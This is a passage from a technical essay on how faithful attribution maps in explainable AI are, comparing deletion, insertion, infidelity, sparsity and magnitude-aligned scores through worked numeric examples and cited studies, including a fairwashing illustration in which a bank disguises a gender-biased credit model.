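Their second example concerns loans. They trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one after another. This is a deletion test with the mean as the replacement value. The predicted risk fell much further when the Shapley values were computed with independent replacement. That result was predictable because, in a linear model, a feature's Shapley value under independent replacement equals the change in the linear score that such a test measures. The ranking that did better was therefore computed by removing features in the same way as the test, an advantage that Blücher and colleagues also measured with images.

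In a third example, Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a sparse model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Conditional replacement spread the credit over the group and recovered more of the 40 genes. But a biologist running this analysis wants to understand the disease and uses the model only as a tool for studying it.

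Chen and colleagues think that most explanations of AI systems should be true to the model. Insertion and deletion tests are meant to measure whether they are, which favours independent replacement. However, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice of replacement method as controversial.

### What training leaves open

The inputs that distinguish f = x₁ from f = x₂ never appear in the training data. Both models fit that data perfectly, and which one a training run produces may depend on something as arbitrary as the random starting weights. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, concede that for a given trained model, replacing the features certainly caused the drop in confidence, but argue that people expect an explanation to reflect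 what the model learned from data. For example, an applicant who asks why a bank refused a loan usually wants to know how the bank treats real applicants.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, show how much freedom training leaves. In their illustration, a bank scores applicants by

0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income

where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The score is in log-odds, the unbounded scale from which the model computes a probability. The formula plainly discriminates against women. The bank then adds taxes as a third feature. Taxes are always 0.4 times income, so the bank can add this term without changing the score of any real applicant:

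1000 × (0.4 × income − taxes)

The term is zero for everyone, but it gives income and taxes enormous weights. Gradient × Input now makes the decision look purely financial.

Anders and colleagues manipulated attribution maps and did not examine deletion tests, but a short calculation shows that the same trick works on deletion tests too. Suppose a male applicant has an income of 1, on a scale where the average is 0. Half of the applicants are women, and gender is unrelated to income. The table gives his score after each removal.

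| Removed | Original model, feature set to 0 | Altered model, feature set to 0 | Either model, conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gender | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Income | 0.9 | −399.1 | 1.0 |
| Taxes | 1.0 | 401.0 | 1.0 |
| Income and taxes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

For the altered model, a deletion test that uses zeros would give a better score to a map that ranks income first than to one that ranks gender first. Conditional replacement reveals the role of gender in both models because it uses only combinations that real applicants could have.

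The altered model does respond strongly to income when taxes stay fixed, as a defender of independent replacement can point out. But that doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether the bank discriminates, since nobody's income changes without their taxes changing too.

Anders and colleagues also prove a general result, assuming that real data vary in only d independent directions, far fewer than the D numbers in an input. For any classifier and any desired attribution map, there is a second classifier that gives the same output on all real data but produces maps that closely match the desired one. With attributions scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared error between its maps and the desired one is at most d/D. For example, if photographs with 3,072 values varied in only 30 directions, the error would be below 0.01. The theorem covers gradients, Gradient × Input and one form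 of layer-wise relevance propagation.

They tried this on three datasets of small images, training networks so that their maps showed the number 42 whatever the picture contained. The maps were close to that target, and accuracy changed by only about 0.2 per cent.

These manipulations were deliberate, so they aren't evidence that ordinary training produces models that behave so oddly. But they show that a model's accuracy on real data is almost no guide to its behaviour on unnatural inputs, which supply most of a deletion test's measurements.

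The most important consideration seems to be whether the altered inputs could turn up in use. Huskies on grass may be rare in the training photographs, but they do exist. If a test presents huskies without snow and shows that the classifier relies on the snow, it has revealed a failure that users may well encounter. They are much less likely to encounter a picture of a bird covered in thousands of scattered black pixels.

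### Does the distortion cancel out?

Many people use the tests only to find out which of two maps is better. They can reply that unnatural inputs distort every map's score equally, so the distortion doesn't affect the comparison. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a version of the test that works this way, reporting each method's loss of accuracy relative to random erasing.

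The reply depends on the distortion being the same for every map. Suppose deletion removes evidence worth 0.30 of the model's score under a compact map and 0.10 under a scattered one. If the unnatural input lowers the score by a further 0.20 for each map, the total falls are 0.50 and 0.30, and the compact map correctly ranks higher. If it instead lowers the score by a further 0.05 for the compact map and 0.30 for the scattered one, the total falls are 0.35 and 0.40, and the worse map ranks higher.

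The evidence suggests that the second case is common. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) reports that, for several attribution methods, blacking out the highest-ranked pixels of ImageNet photographs changed a VGG-16 network's output about as much as blacking out random pixels. The paper attributes this to the many separate artefacts that random removal creates, which easily confuse the network. Wang and Wang's shuffling experiment supports this explanation more directly, because scattering the removed pixels within the region that Grad-CAM ranked highest made the score fall faster.

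*Full-Gradient Representation* proposes removing the least important pixels first and preferring the map that changes the output least. It claims only that this partly separates the effect of artefacts from the effect of losing important pixels, which seems right. Isolated black pixels still disturb the network, so the test is probably still biased, but now against scattered maps instead of in their favour.

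Even a distortion that affects two maps equally can spoil the comparison between them, because a probability can't fall below zero. Suppose an intact image has log-odds of 4, and removing the top pixels lowers the log-odds by 3 for a good map and by 1 for a poor one. The probabilities are then 0.73 and 0.95. If the unnatural look of the altered images lowers both log-odds by a further 6, the probabilities become 0.007 and 0.047. The order is still correct, but the gap has shrunk from 0.22 to 0.04, and ordinary variation between images could hide it. Something like this may explain why four very different maps looked alike on the ResNet that Jain and colleagues tested.

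*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) offers weaker evidence against the idea that the distortion cancels. Its test fills gaps by inpainting, and it ranks attribution methods very differently from older tests, especially for convolutional networks. It also puts good methods further ahead of random selection. If the distortion cancelled, making the images more natural should not have changed the ranking much. But as the linear example showed, a new fill can change the ranking for other reasons. The paper also reports a study in which people chose which of two maps better fitted the image and the classification, but their choices measure only plausibility.

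Cancellation is a reasonable assumption when the patches removed for each map have the same size and similar shapes, and the model's score stays well above its minimum. The assumption is poor for the very common comparison between a speckled gradient map and a smooth Grad-CAM map.

### Matching the comparison to its use

Shanklin and colleagues offer a way to organise the dispute. They describe a measure of faithfulness by three choices:

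- **Comparisons:** which altered inputs to set beside the original.
- **Assessment:** which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour.
- **Aggregation:** how to combine the assessments into one number.

For insertion, the comparisons are the images with the top-ranked pixels restored, the assessment is the model's score for the original class, and the aggregation is an average. Shanklin and colleagues express eight measures in this form. Some test whether the attribution values predict changes in the score. Others test whether the score changes when the important features change, or whether it stays about the same when only those features remain.

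They use an example with four features, each either present or absent, to prove that such measures can disagree. The full input scores 20, and removing only feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1 respectively. Each feature by itself scores 0. The next table compares three maps. The middle columns give the model's score when only a map's top two features remain (higher is better) and when those two are missing (lower is better). The last two columns extend the example to full insertion and deletion tests.

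| Order of features | Top two kept | Top two removed | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 6 | 7.50 | 6.00 |
| 2, 3, 1, 4 | 7 | 5 | 9.00 | 8.00 |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 6 | 1 | 8.25 | 7.25 |

Keeping the top two features favours the second map, and removing them favours the third. The first map does best on infidelity, which measures how well attribution values predict changes in the score. The full insertion test ranks the second map first and the first map last, and the full deletion test reverses that order.

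The features interact, so the ones that matter most when everything else is present differ from the ones that have the most effect on their own. This disagreement doesn't require strange inputs or a badly behaved model, and a perfectly natural way of removing pixels would not eliminate it.

Shanklin and colleagues consider three explanations for such conflicts: researchers may hold rival ideas of what faithfulness is, measure the same quantity with different errors, or share a general idea that leaves important details open. They favour the third. An attribution map doesn't specify what its scores mean, so someone has to decide that before testing it and justify the decision by what the map is for.

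Shanklin and colleagues apply this to the notices American lenders send to rejected applicants. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the stated reasons by Shapley values, which divide up the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile. The choice of profile depends partly on the purpose of the notice, which should explain why the bank refused the application instead of approving it and show the applicant where it fell short. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a profile close to the approval threshold over one well above it, such as the 75th-percentile profile in the bank's illustration.

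The purpose is less helpful for deciding how to handle interactions. Suppose that a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice would. Ranking factors by what each correction would achieve isn't a general solution. If an applicant has two faults and either is enough to trigger the same penalty, correcting only one achieves nothing, so the notice would mention neither.

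So the intended use can rule out some tests without identifying a single correct one. The framework also gives little guidance on handling out-of-distribution inputs, which Shanklin and colleagues treat mainly as a measurement problem. But in an insertion or deletion test, the replacement value has the same role as the bank's reference profile. Anyone who replaces pixels with black or a blur should be able to explain what question about the model that choice is meant to answer.

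## What is lost when only the order counts?

Even if everyone accepts the replacement value and the model copes well with the altered images, an insertion or deletion test uses the scores in an attribution map only to sort the pixels. This goes back to the region perturbation test of 2015, for which Samek and colleagues defined a heatmap as an ordered set of locations. Gomez and colleagues object that two maps can look very different and still get the same result.

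### Why the AUC stays the same

Let a(i) be the map's score for feature i, and let φ be any strictly increasing function, so that φ(s) > φ(t) whenever s > t. Replace every a(i) with φ(a(i)). Then:

1. φ(a(i)) > φ(a(j)) exactly when a(i) > a(j), so sorting gives the same order.
2. The same order gives the same top k features, and so the same mask M(k), at every step.
3. The same masks give the same altered images, so the model's outputs h(0) to h(n) don't change.
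4. The AUC depends only on those outputs, so it doesn't change either.

The proof holds for any model, replacement value and step size. It covers adding a constant to the scores, multiplying them by a positive number and squaring positive scores. A test on four patches can produce at most 24 different AUCs, one for each order of the patches, however many maps it scores.

The proof assumes a fixed rule for ordering tied scores, because a strictly increasing function keeps equal scores equal. Møller and colleagues include this rule in their definition of a ranking. If software breaks ties at random, the same map can get different AUCs on different runs. Rounding the scores or setting negative ones to zero can also change the AUC by creating new ties.

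Grouping pixels is a bigger exception to the rule that only their order counts. Many tests remove whole patches, ordered by the average score of their pixels. Suppose an uneven patch has two pixels with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and an even patch has two pixels with scores of 0.6. The averages are 0.5 and 0.6, so the even patch is removed first. Squaring the scores keeps the pixels in the same order but changes the averages to 0.41 and 0.36, so the uneven patch is now removed first. The sizes of the pixel scores therefore affect a patch-based test, but only by changing the order of the patches. If patches were ranked by their highest pixel score instead, any change that kept the pixels in order would also keep the patches in order.

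Some tests don't even use the full order. If a test removes pixels in batches, the order within a batch doesn't affect the score. Samek and colleagues removed only the first 100 regions, so the order of the remaining 84% of the image did not count.

### Three maps with the same score

The four-patch model from the first section adds up contributions of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The table compares three maps of patches 1 to 4, each summing to 1. The last column gives the score a reader would expect from the model without patch 1 if the map's values were contributions.

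| Map | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Deletion AUC | Expected score without patch 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.3125 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.015 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.3125 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.3125 | 0.72 |

All three maps get the best possible deletion AUC and the best possible insertion AUC (0.6875), but only Map A is right. A reader of Map B would conclude that the prediction rests almost entirely on patch 1, but the model still scores 0.50 without it. A reader of Map C would conclude that the model uses the whole image about equally, although patch 4 contributes only a tenth as much as patch 1.

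A rank-only score can also put a badly wrong map ahead of a nearly correct one. A map with the values 0.50, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.11 is off by at most 0.06 on any patch, while Map B is off by 0.47 on patch 1. But the nearly correct map has the last two patches in the wrong order, so its deletion AUC is 0.3375, which is worse than Map B's.

Rounding can also change map C's score. Rounded to one decimal place, its values are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. If the test breaks both ties the wrong way, the AUC rises from 0.3125 to 0.3875.

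### A softmax, a constant and a warplane

Gomez and colleagues demonstrated the invariance on a bird photograph from CUB-200-2011. They computed a map for a ResNet50 with Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that doesn't use gradients. They then multiplied its scores s(i) by a coefficient c and applied a softmax:

new score of pixel i = exp(c × s(i)) / (sum of exp(c × s(j)) over all pixels j)

The denominator is the same for every pixel, so the order doesn't change, but the ratios do. If two pixels' scores differ by 0.3, the higher one becomes 1.35 times the lower when c is 1, and about 20 times the lower when c is 10. Larger coefficients therefore concentrate the map on a small area. Gomez and colleagues show four maps that look very different but have the same deletion and insertion scores.

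The proof guarantees this result, so the pictures mainly illustrate how much a map's appearance can vary. They don't show which of the four maps best describes the ResNet50. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a more focused map may be easier to understand, but say this still needs testing on people. They also report that, in existing user studies, saliency maps had little effect on people's understanding of a model or their trust in it. One study found that maps helped people predict a model's output, but only slightly.

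Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024) give two further cases in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*. They took a Guided Backpropagation map for a photograph of an oystercatcher, a wading bird, and added a constant, 5% or 10% of the map's maximum, to every pixel. The insertion score stayed the same because adding a constant doesn't change the order of the pixels.

Critics of rank-only scoring consider it a fault because they think a map conveys the ratios between scores. Multiplying every score by the same number preserves these ratios, but adding a constant doesn't. In Map A, patch 1 scores 0.50 and patch 4 scores 0.05, a ratio of 10. Adding 0.05 to every patch makes the scores 0.55 and 0.10, a ratio of 5.5. The critics' argument works if a score of zero means that the pixel had no effect, but not every method uses zero that way.

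Their other case compares two methods on a photograph of a warplane. A variant of Integrated Gradients produced a map with visible noise in the background, and Guided Backpropagation produced a cleaner one. The noisy map scored higher on the insertion test, 0.992 against 0.975, with curves rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Walker and colleagues argue that the test should have penalised the noise, since the two maps are otherwise nearly identical, and they propose a score that does penalise it.

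This case is less convincing than the oystercatcher. The two maps come from different methods, and the gap in their scores reflects a real difference in how they rank the pixels. The noisy map may have put the most useful pixels first. The gap is also tiny. If each curve had jumped from 0 to 1, the jumps would have come after restoring 0.8% and 2.5% of the pixels. Once a curve reaches its maximum, the remaining pixels can't change the score, whether the map leaves them clean or covers them with noise.

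A clean map isn't necessarily more faithful, either. In the retraining tests of Hooker and colleagues, Guided Backpropagation almost always did worse than a random ranking. But the warplane example does show that we can learn little from an insertion score about the background of a map, which may take up most of what a person sees.

### When the sizes of the scores matter

People usually view an attribution map as a picture whose colours show the size of each score. They would see one bright patch in Map B and an even glow in Map C. Samek and colleagues thought a good heatmap should highlight the relevant regions and little else. Their perturbation test could not measure this, so they checked it separately, partly by how well the maps compressed as image files. On ImageNet photographs, the average PNG file was 154 kilobytes for layer-wise relevance propagation and 177 for simple gradients.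 Smaller files suggest less noise, but a map with little noise can still highlight the wrong region.

Any claim that one feature counts twice as much as another also depends on the sizes of the scores. Gomez and colleagues call a map perfectly calibrated if the ratio between any two scores equals the ratio between the two features' effects on the model. In the example, patch 1 contributes 1.67 times as much as patch 2. The ratio of their scores is 1.67 in Map A, 65 in Map B and 1.08 in Map C.

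The order of patches within one image also can't be used to compare images. Every image has a highest-ranked patch, even if no patch has much effect. Suppose a second image has contributions of 0.05, 0.03, 0.015 and 0.005, a tenth of those in the first. A method that produced Map A for both images would get the best possible AUCs on both, but someone comparing the maps would wrongly conclude that the top patch mattered equally in each image.

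Some methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation under its strict rules, produce scores that should add up to the model's output. Samek and colleagues point out that their test doesn't depend on this property, so layer-wise relevance propagation gains no unfair advantage from it. The test also can't check whether the scores add up correctly. Multiplying every score by 10 would make the total ten times too large and leave the AUC unchanged.

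Adding up the scores to check the total is also a weak test. Maps A, B and C each add up to 1, which is the model's output. All three pass both this check and the test of the order, but two are badly wrong.

### The case for scoring only the order

Many methods produce scores on scales with no obvious meaning, so it may be unfair to judge them on more than the order. RISE is a good example. Petsiuk and colleagues define a pixel's importance as the model's expected score when that pixel is visible and random masks hide parts of the rest. Suppose each of the four patches is visible half of the time, independently of the others. The RISE value of patch 1 is then its own 0.50 plus half of what the other patches contribute:

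0.50 + ½ × (0.30 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.75

The other patches get 0.65, 0.575 and 0.525, and a patch with no effect on the model would get 0.5. The order is correct, but patch 1 scores only 1.4 times as high as patch 4, although it contributes 10 times as much. A comparison of ratios would therefore make RISE look poor because of the 0.5 offset built into its definition. Subtracting 0.5 and doubling the result recovers the contributions exactly, so the sizes contain useful information, but only for someone who knows the offset.

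In other methods, the size of a score means even less. Samek and colleagues note that scores from the deconvolution method have no clear relation to the model's output. Møller and colleagues, whose maps come from a network trained to optimise the AUC, state that only the order of the values in those maps is meaningful.

For some purposes, the order is enough. A developer who wants to inspect the 20 most important words, or a lender who must list the main reasons for a refusal, only needs to know which features come first. Maps A, B and C would all lead to the same choice.

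A rank-only score also avoids rewarding a method for the way someone draws its maps. Gomez and colleagues rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 before measuring how focused it was, because methods' scores come in so many ranges. This rescaling removes any constant, so it would make the original oystercatcher map and the altered versions identical. It can also mislead, because the rescaled Map C (1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0) seems to show a strong preference for patch 1 and looks close to the rescaled Map A (1, 0.56, 0.22 and 0).

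Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present this independence from appearance as a merit in *PhaseWin*. Their method divides an image into regions and searches directly for an order in which to insert them. To compare it with methods that score pixels, they combine the pixel scores in each region and rank the regions. They say the comparison therefore mainly reflects the order of the regions, not how the raw heatmaps look. That is mostly right, but combining the pixel scores can make their sizes matter again, as the even and uneven patches showed. Squaring all the pixel scores before combining them could therefore change a map's result.

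The defence is sound for methods that only rank pixels. It fails when a paper reports a good AUC and then interprets the bright and dark areas of the map, because the AUC is no evidence of how bright those areas should be. A researcher who wants to show only what the test checked could colour each pixel by its rank, which would make maps A, B and C look identical.

### Which order gets the best score?

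Hama, Mase and Owen (2023), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, show that sorting features by a correct measure of their contributions doesn't always give the best AUC. They derive a formula for the AUC from the model's main effects (what each feature adds by itself) and interactions (what a group of features adds only when all of them are present).

A deletion test loses an interaction as soon as it removes the first feature in the group. An insertion test gains the interaction only when it restores the last one. Write Δ(S) for the effect of a group S, which may be a single feature. If both tests use the same replacement value, the fully replaced input scores 0, and the trapezoidal rule gives the area, then

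deletion AUC = (1/n) × sum over S of Δ(S) × (lowest rank number in S − ½)

insertion AUC = (1/n) × sum over S of Δ(S) × (n + ½ − highest rank number in S)

For an additive model, the deletion formula reduces to the one in the first section.

Hama and colleagues prove that sorting by Shapley values is optimal when the model is an increasing function of an additive model. Logistic regression, for example, adds up contributions and converts the total into a probability. Removing the largest contributions first leaves the smallest possible total, and therefore the lowest possible probability, at every step.

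This result can fail when features interact, as in the loan example from the previous section. The Shapley values there are 3 for late payments, 2.5 for recent inquiries, and 2 each for credit history and credit use. The last two raise the log-odds of default only in combination. The table compares the Shapley order with another order, with log-odds given relative to an application with none of these faults.

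| Order of removal | Log-odds after each step | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries, history, credit use | 9.5, 6.5, 4, 0, 0 | 3.81 |
| History, late payments, inquiries, credit use | 9.5, 5.5, 2.5, 0, 0 | 3.19 |

The second order is the best possible for deletion, but it is a strange ranking of importance. Credit history and credit use have the same role in the model, yet one comes first and the other last. Removing either one cancels the whole interaction, so removing the other has no further effect.

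In practice, Shapley values still seem to do well. Hama and colleagues compared several methods on two datasets, and Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, performed best overall. Integrated Gradients was nearly as good and much faster.

Møller and colleagues identify a condition, which they call monotonicity, that makes the best order easier to interpret. For each k, some set of k features best preserves the model's output when all other features are missing. Monotonicity holds when each of these sets contains the one before it. There is then an order whose top k features are the best set for every k, and this order must also have the highest insertion AUC.

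The loan model does not meet this condition. Late payments add the most of any single fault, 3, and the best pair is late payments and inquiries, which together add 5.5. The best three are history, credit use and late payments, which together add 7. Because that set leaves out inquiries, no single order can give both the best pair and the best three.

The condition also affects how easily a search can find the best order. If it holds, a greedy search, which keeps adding whichever feature helps most, finds the best order. Without it, a search may have to consider far more possibilities, and 50 image regions have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orders. Researchers often justify greedy search by assuming diminishing returns, meaning that a region adds less when more regions are already present. Gu and colleagues prove that this justification fails for a common objective, which combines how well a set of regions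 works alone with how much the model loses without it:

F(X) = G(X) + G(all) − G(all except X)

G is the model's score for a set of regions. The values of F for a set and for its complement add up to 2 × G(all), so if one has diminishing returns, the other must have increasing returns. Both can have diminishing returns only if every region adds a fixed amount, which rules out interactions between regions. Greedy search may still work well, as it did in their experiments, but the usual guarantee doesn't apply.

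Møller and colleagues concede that monotonicity is "arguably unrealistic" for many real models, but argue that anyone who presents a single attribution map already assumes it, since otherwise each number of features would need its own map. This is true when someone reads the map as an order in which the top k features are the best k, but not when they read it as shares of credit. The Shapley values in the loan example are well defined and add up to 9.5, even though no single order gives the best set of every size.

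## Do measures that use the size of the scores work better?

To judge the values in an attribution map as well as their order, researchers have to decide what the values should predict. Most expect them to predict changes in the model's output. If two patches have scores of 0.50 and 0.30, for example, removing both should lower the output by 0.80. Maps A, B and C from the previous section imply very different changes, although they get the same insertion and deletion scores.

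### Do the scores add up?

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, called the exact version of this requirement Sensitivity-n. A map satisfies it if, for every set S of n features,

sum of a(i) over S = f(x) − f(x with S set to zero)

When n is 1, each score must equal the drop from removing that feature alone. When n is the total number of features, only the sum of all the scores matters. Maps A, B and C all pass this second check.

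No map can satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n if the features interact. Suppose a model outputs 1 when at least one of two patches is present and 0 otherwise. Removing one patch changes nothing, so Sensitivity-1 requires the map to give each patch a score of 0. Removing both lowers the output by 1, so Sensitivity-2 requires the two scores to add up to 1. Ancona and colleagues prove that five common methods, including Integrated Gradients and occlusion of single features, satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model behaves linearly.

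They therefore measured how close each method comes. For each n, they set 100 random sets of n features to zero and computed the Pearson correlation between each set's total score and the resulting drop in output. This correlation is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. They averaged the results over 1,000 inputs from each dataset.

Occlusion was best at identifying the few most important features, but its correlation fell steadily as n grew. Integrated Gradients was better at capturing the joint effect of many features. For one handwritten zero, deleting pixels in occlusion's order changed the output faster for about the first 20 pixels, after which the Integrated Gradients order changed it faster. The Sensitivity-n curves for different methods can therefore cross.

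Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, proposed a very similar measure called faithfulness correlation. It allows any replacement value and uses sets of one fixed size:

corr over sets S of size n: (sum of a(i) over S, f(x) − f(x with S replaced))

Nobody can test every set of pixels, and Bhatt and colleagues warn that a random sample may give an inaccurate estimate. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) notes that μ-Fidelity, another correlation measure, may be unstable and produce outliers.

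Another weakness, which more sampling would not fix, is that faithfulness correlation ignores a constant added to every score. Because all the sets are the same size, the constant adds the same amount to every sum, and this shift doesn't change the correlation. For the additive four-patch model, the faithfulness correlation over all sets of a given size equals the correlation between the scores and the true contributions. Map A gets 1.00, Map B gets 0.86, and Map C gets 0.99 even though it is nearly flat.

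Mixing sets of different sizes would help, since a constant then adds more to the larger sets. If each patch has an even chance of being in a set, the correlations are 1.00, 0.84 and 0.87.

### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with a squared error. They subtract a random change I from the input and compare the change in output that the map predicts with the change that occurs:

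infidelity = E[(sum over i of I(i) × a(i) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

In this form, a(i) is a score per unit of change. For maps of contributions, like A, B and C, the first sum is the total score of the removed features. Lower values are better.

If the test removes one of the four patches at random, the infidelity is 0 for Map A, 0.081 for Map B and 0.022 for Map C. Unlike a correlation, infidelity penalises a map with the wrong scale. Multiplying every score in Map A by 10 raises its infidelity from 0 to 7.39.

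This strictness can be unfair. Anyone who knows the offset of the RISE values from the previous section (0.75, 0.65, 0.575 and 0.525) can recover the contributions exactly. The values' correlation with the contributions is 1.00, yet their infidelity is 0.148, worse than Map B's. As Shanklin and colleagues argue, which measure is right depends on what the map's values are supposed to mean.

The result also depends on the choice of I. Yeh and colleagues prove that different choices make different attribution methods optimal:

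- If I is a tiny change to one feature, the best map is the gradient.
- If I sets one feature at a time to zero, the best map comes from occlusion.
- If I removes sets of features with a particular set of probabilities, the best map consists of Shapley values.

So infidelity isn't a neutral test of these three methods, because the choice of I largely determines which one scores best. The choice of replacement value has a similar effect on a deletion test.

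For ImageNet photographs, Yeh and colleagues removed square patches. They reasoned that removing randomly scattered pixels removes little information, because the neighbouring pixels remain. Guided Backpropagation had an infidelity of 0.15, compared with 0.24 for Integrated Gradients and 0.25 for gradients. A map computed to minimise this same measure scored 0.04, as the team had expected.

They also tested whether low infidelity helps people. They trained one model to recognise birds and frogs from the picture and another to do so from a caption beside it. Sixteen participants looked at attribution maps and judged whether each model used the picture or the caption. Participants were right 88% of the time with the map that minimised infidelity, and between 47% and 53% of the time, close to chance, with three other kinds of map.

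This result is encouraging, but the setting favoured the winning map. Its perturbations removed either the left or the right half of the image, the same distinction participants had to make. Each participant did eight tasks, and each kind of map received only 32 answers.

### Sparsity and calibration

Gomez and colleagues proposed three measures to report alongside the usual AUCs. Sparsity describes how focused a map is. They first rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1, then compute

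Sparsity = highest score / mean score

Their other two measures test calibration, which is whether the scores are proportional to the features' effects. Deletion Correlation removes features in the map's order, as a deletion test does, and records the drop at each step, h(k−1) − h(k). It then computes the Pearson correlation between these drops and the scores of the removed features. Insertion Correlation inserts features into a blurred image and correlates their scores with the rises instead.

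Bhatt and colleagues instead measure focus with entropy. They divide each absolute score by the total to get a share p(i), then compute −sum of p(i) × ln p(i). The entropy is 0 if one feature has all the credit and highest if all features share it equally. The table shows these measures for the three maps.

| Map | Sparsity | Entropy | Deletion Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.25 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
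| B | 3.94 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| C | 2.00 | 1.38 | 0.99 |

Map B is the most focused by both measures, although it is badly wrong. Neither measure uses the model, so neither shows whether the focus is justified. Gomez and colleagues accept this limitation because they designed Sparsity to supplement measures that do use the model.

Sparsity also fails to show how flat Map C is, because the rescaling stretches its scores. Without rescaling, its Sparsity would be 1.12, close to the 1 of a completely flat map. Map C's entropy, which needs no rescaling, is 1.38, just below the maximum of 1.39 for four patches.

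Deletion Correlation has the same weakness as faithfulness correlation. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change either measure, so Map C passes with a Deletion Correlation of 0.99. If the insertion test used the same replacement value, Insertion Correlation would give the same three numbers, because each patch in this model adds the same amount whenever it appears.

The correlations were much lower on real networks. Gomez and colleagues used bird photographs to score six kinds of map for a ResNet50, along with maps built into five other networks. Deletion Correlation ranged from 0.10 for ProtoPNet, a network that compares images with learned examples, to 0.57 for RISE. Insertion Correlation ranged from −0.12 to 0.04, so the maps' scores matched the rises in the network's output about as well as random numbers would. Gomez and colleagues don't treat the low correlations as a failure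 of the methods, since nobody had designed them to be calibrated.

The Insertion Correlations may be near zero because the class score rises late in the test, rather than because the attribution scores are uninformative. For the ResNet50, the insertion AUCs were only 0.16 to 0.27, so the class score stayed low for most of the test. The largest rises must have come late, when the test was restoring low-scoring regions. If a classifier needs several parts of a bird to recognise the species, restoring the first part won't raise the class score, however important that part is.

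Deletion Correlation has a similar problem with redundant evidence. If either of two patches is enough for the prediction, Shapley values split the credit equally between them. But removing one patch has no effect, and then removing the other causes the whole drop. A map with scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 therefore gets a Deletion Correlation of only 0.58, although it is correct to score the two patches equally.

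### Magnitude Aligned Scoring

Walker and colleagues keep the insertion and deletion curves but add a penalty for scores of the wrong size. Their measure, Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), compares two curves:

- M(k) is the model's score after k steps, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and adjusted so that an insertion curve never falls and a deletion curve never rises.
- D(k) is the share of the map's total absolute score that belongs to the features present in the image after k steps.

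If the scores are proportional to the features' effects, the curves coincide. Otherwise, the area between them counts against the map:

MAS insertion = area under M − area between M and D

MAS deletion = area under M + area between M and D

As usual, higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better. Walker and colleagues also report the insertion score minus the deletion score. They clip the penalised curves to the range from 0 to 1 and rescale them to fill that range.

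For the four-patch model, the insertion curve M is 0, 0.50, 0.80, 0.95, 1 for all three maps. The next table shows how D differs. Its areas use the trapezoidal rule, as *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) does when it applies MAS to models that take images and text. Clipping and rescaling have no effect here, because every penalised curve already runs from 0 to 1.

| Map | D after 1 patch | D after 2 | D after 3 | Area between curves | MAS insertion |
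|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.6875 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.985 | 0.995 | 0.1750 | 0.5125 |
| C | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.1625 | 0.5250 |

MAS correctly separates Map A from the other two. Here it works clearly better than the ordinary AUC, which is 0.6875 for all three maps, and Deletion Correlation, which barely detects the fault in Map C.

MAS still ignores some information. D is a share of the total, so multiplying every score by 10 doesn't change it. It also uses absolute values, so strong evidence against a class counts the same as strong evidence for it. Ancona and colleagues found that negative evidence is real, because removing it raised the model's output. A falling insertion curve is one sign of negative evidence, and the adjustment that stops the curve from falling removes that sign.

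### What happens when the score rises early

A simple piece of algebra shows a less obvious problem. At each step of an insertion test, the penalised score M − |M − D| equals

- D, if D is no larger than M
- 2M − D, if D is larger than M

Suppose the model reaches its maximum score after the first few pixels. From then on, M is 1 and D is at most 1, so the penalised score equals D, which depends only on the map. The area under D is (1 + G)/2, where G is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. With many pixels, MAS insertion therefore measures how unequally the map distributes its scores, and it gives the highest score to the map that concentrates them most.

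This happens with the warplane from the previous section, where both model curves reached their maximum almost immediately and the noisier map, from a version of Integrated Gradients, scored slightly higher. That map had a penalty of 0.183 and a MAS score of 0.809, while the cleaner Guided Backpropagation map had a penalty of 0.067 and a MAS score of 0.908. The ranking therefore reversed mostly because the Guided Backpropagation map is more concentrated.

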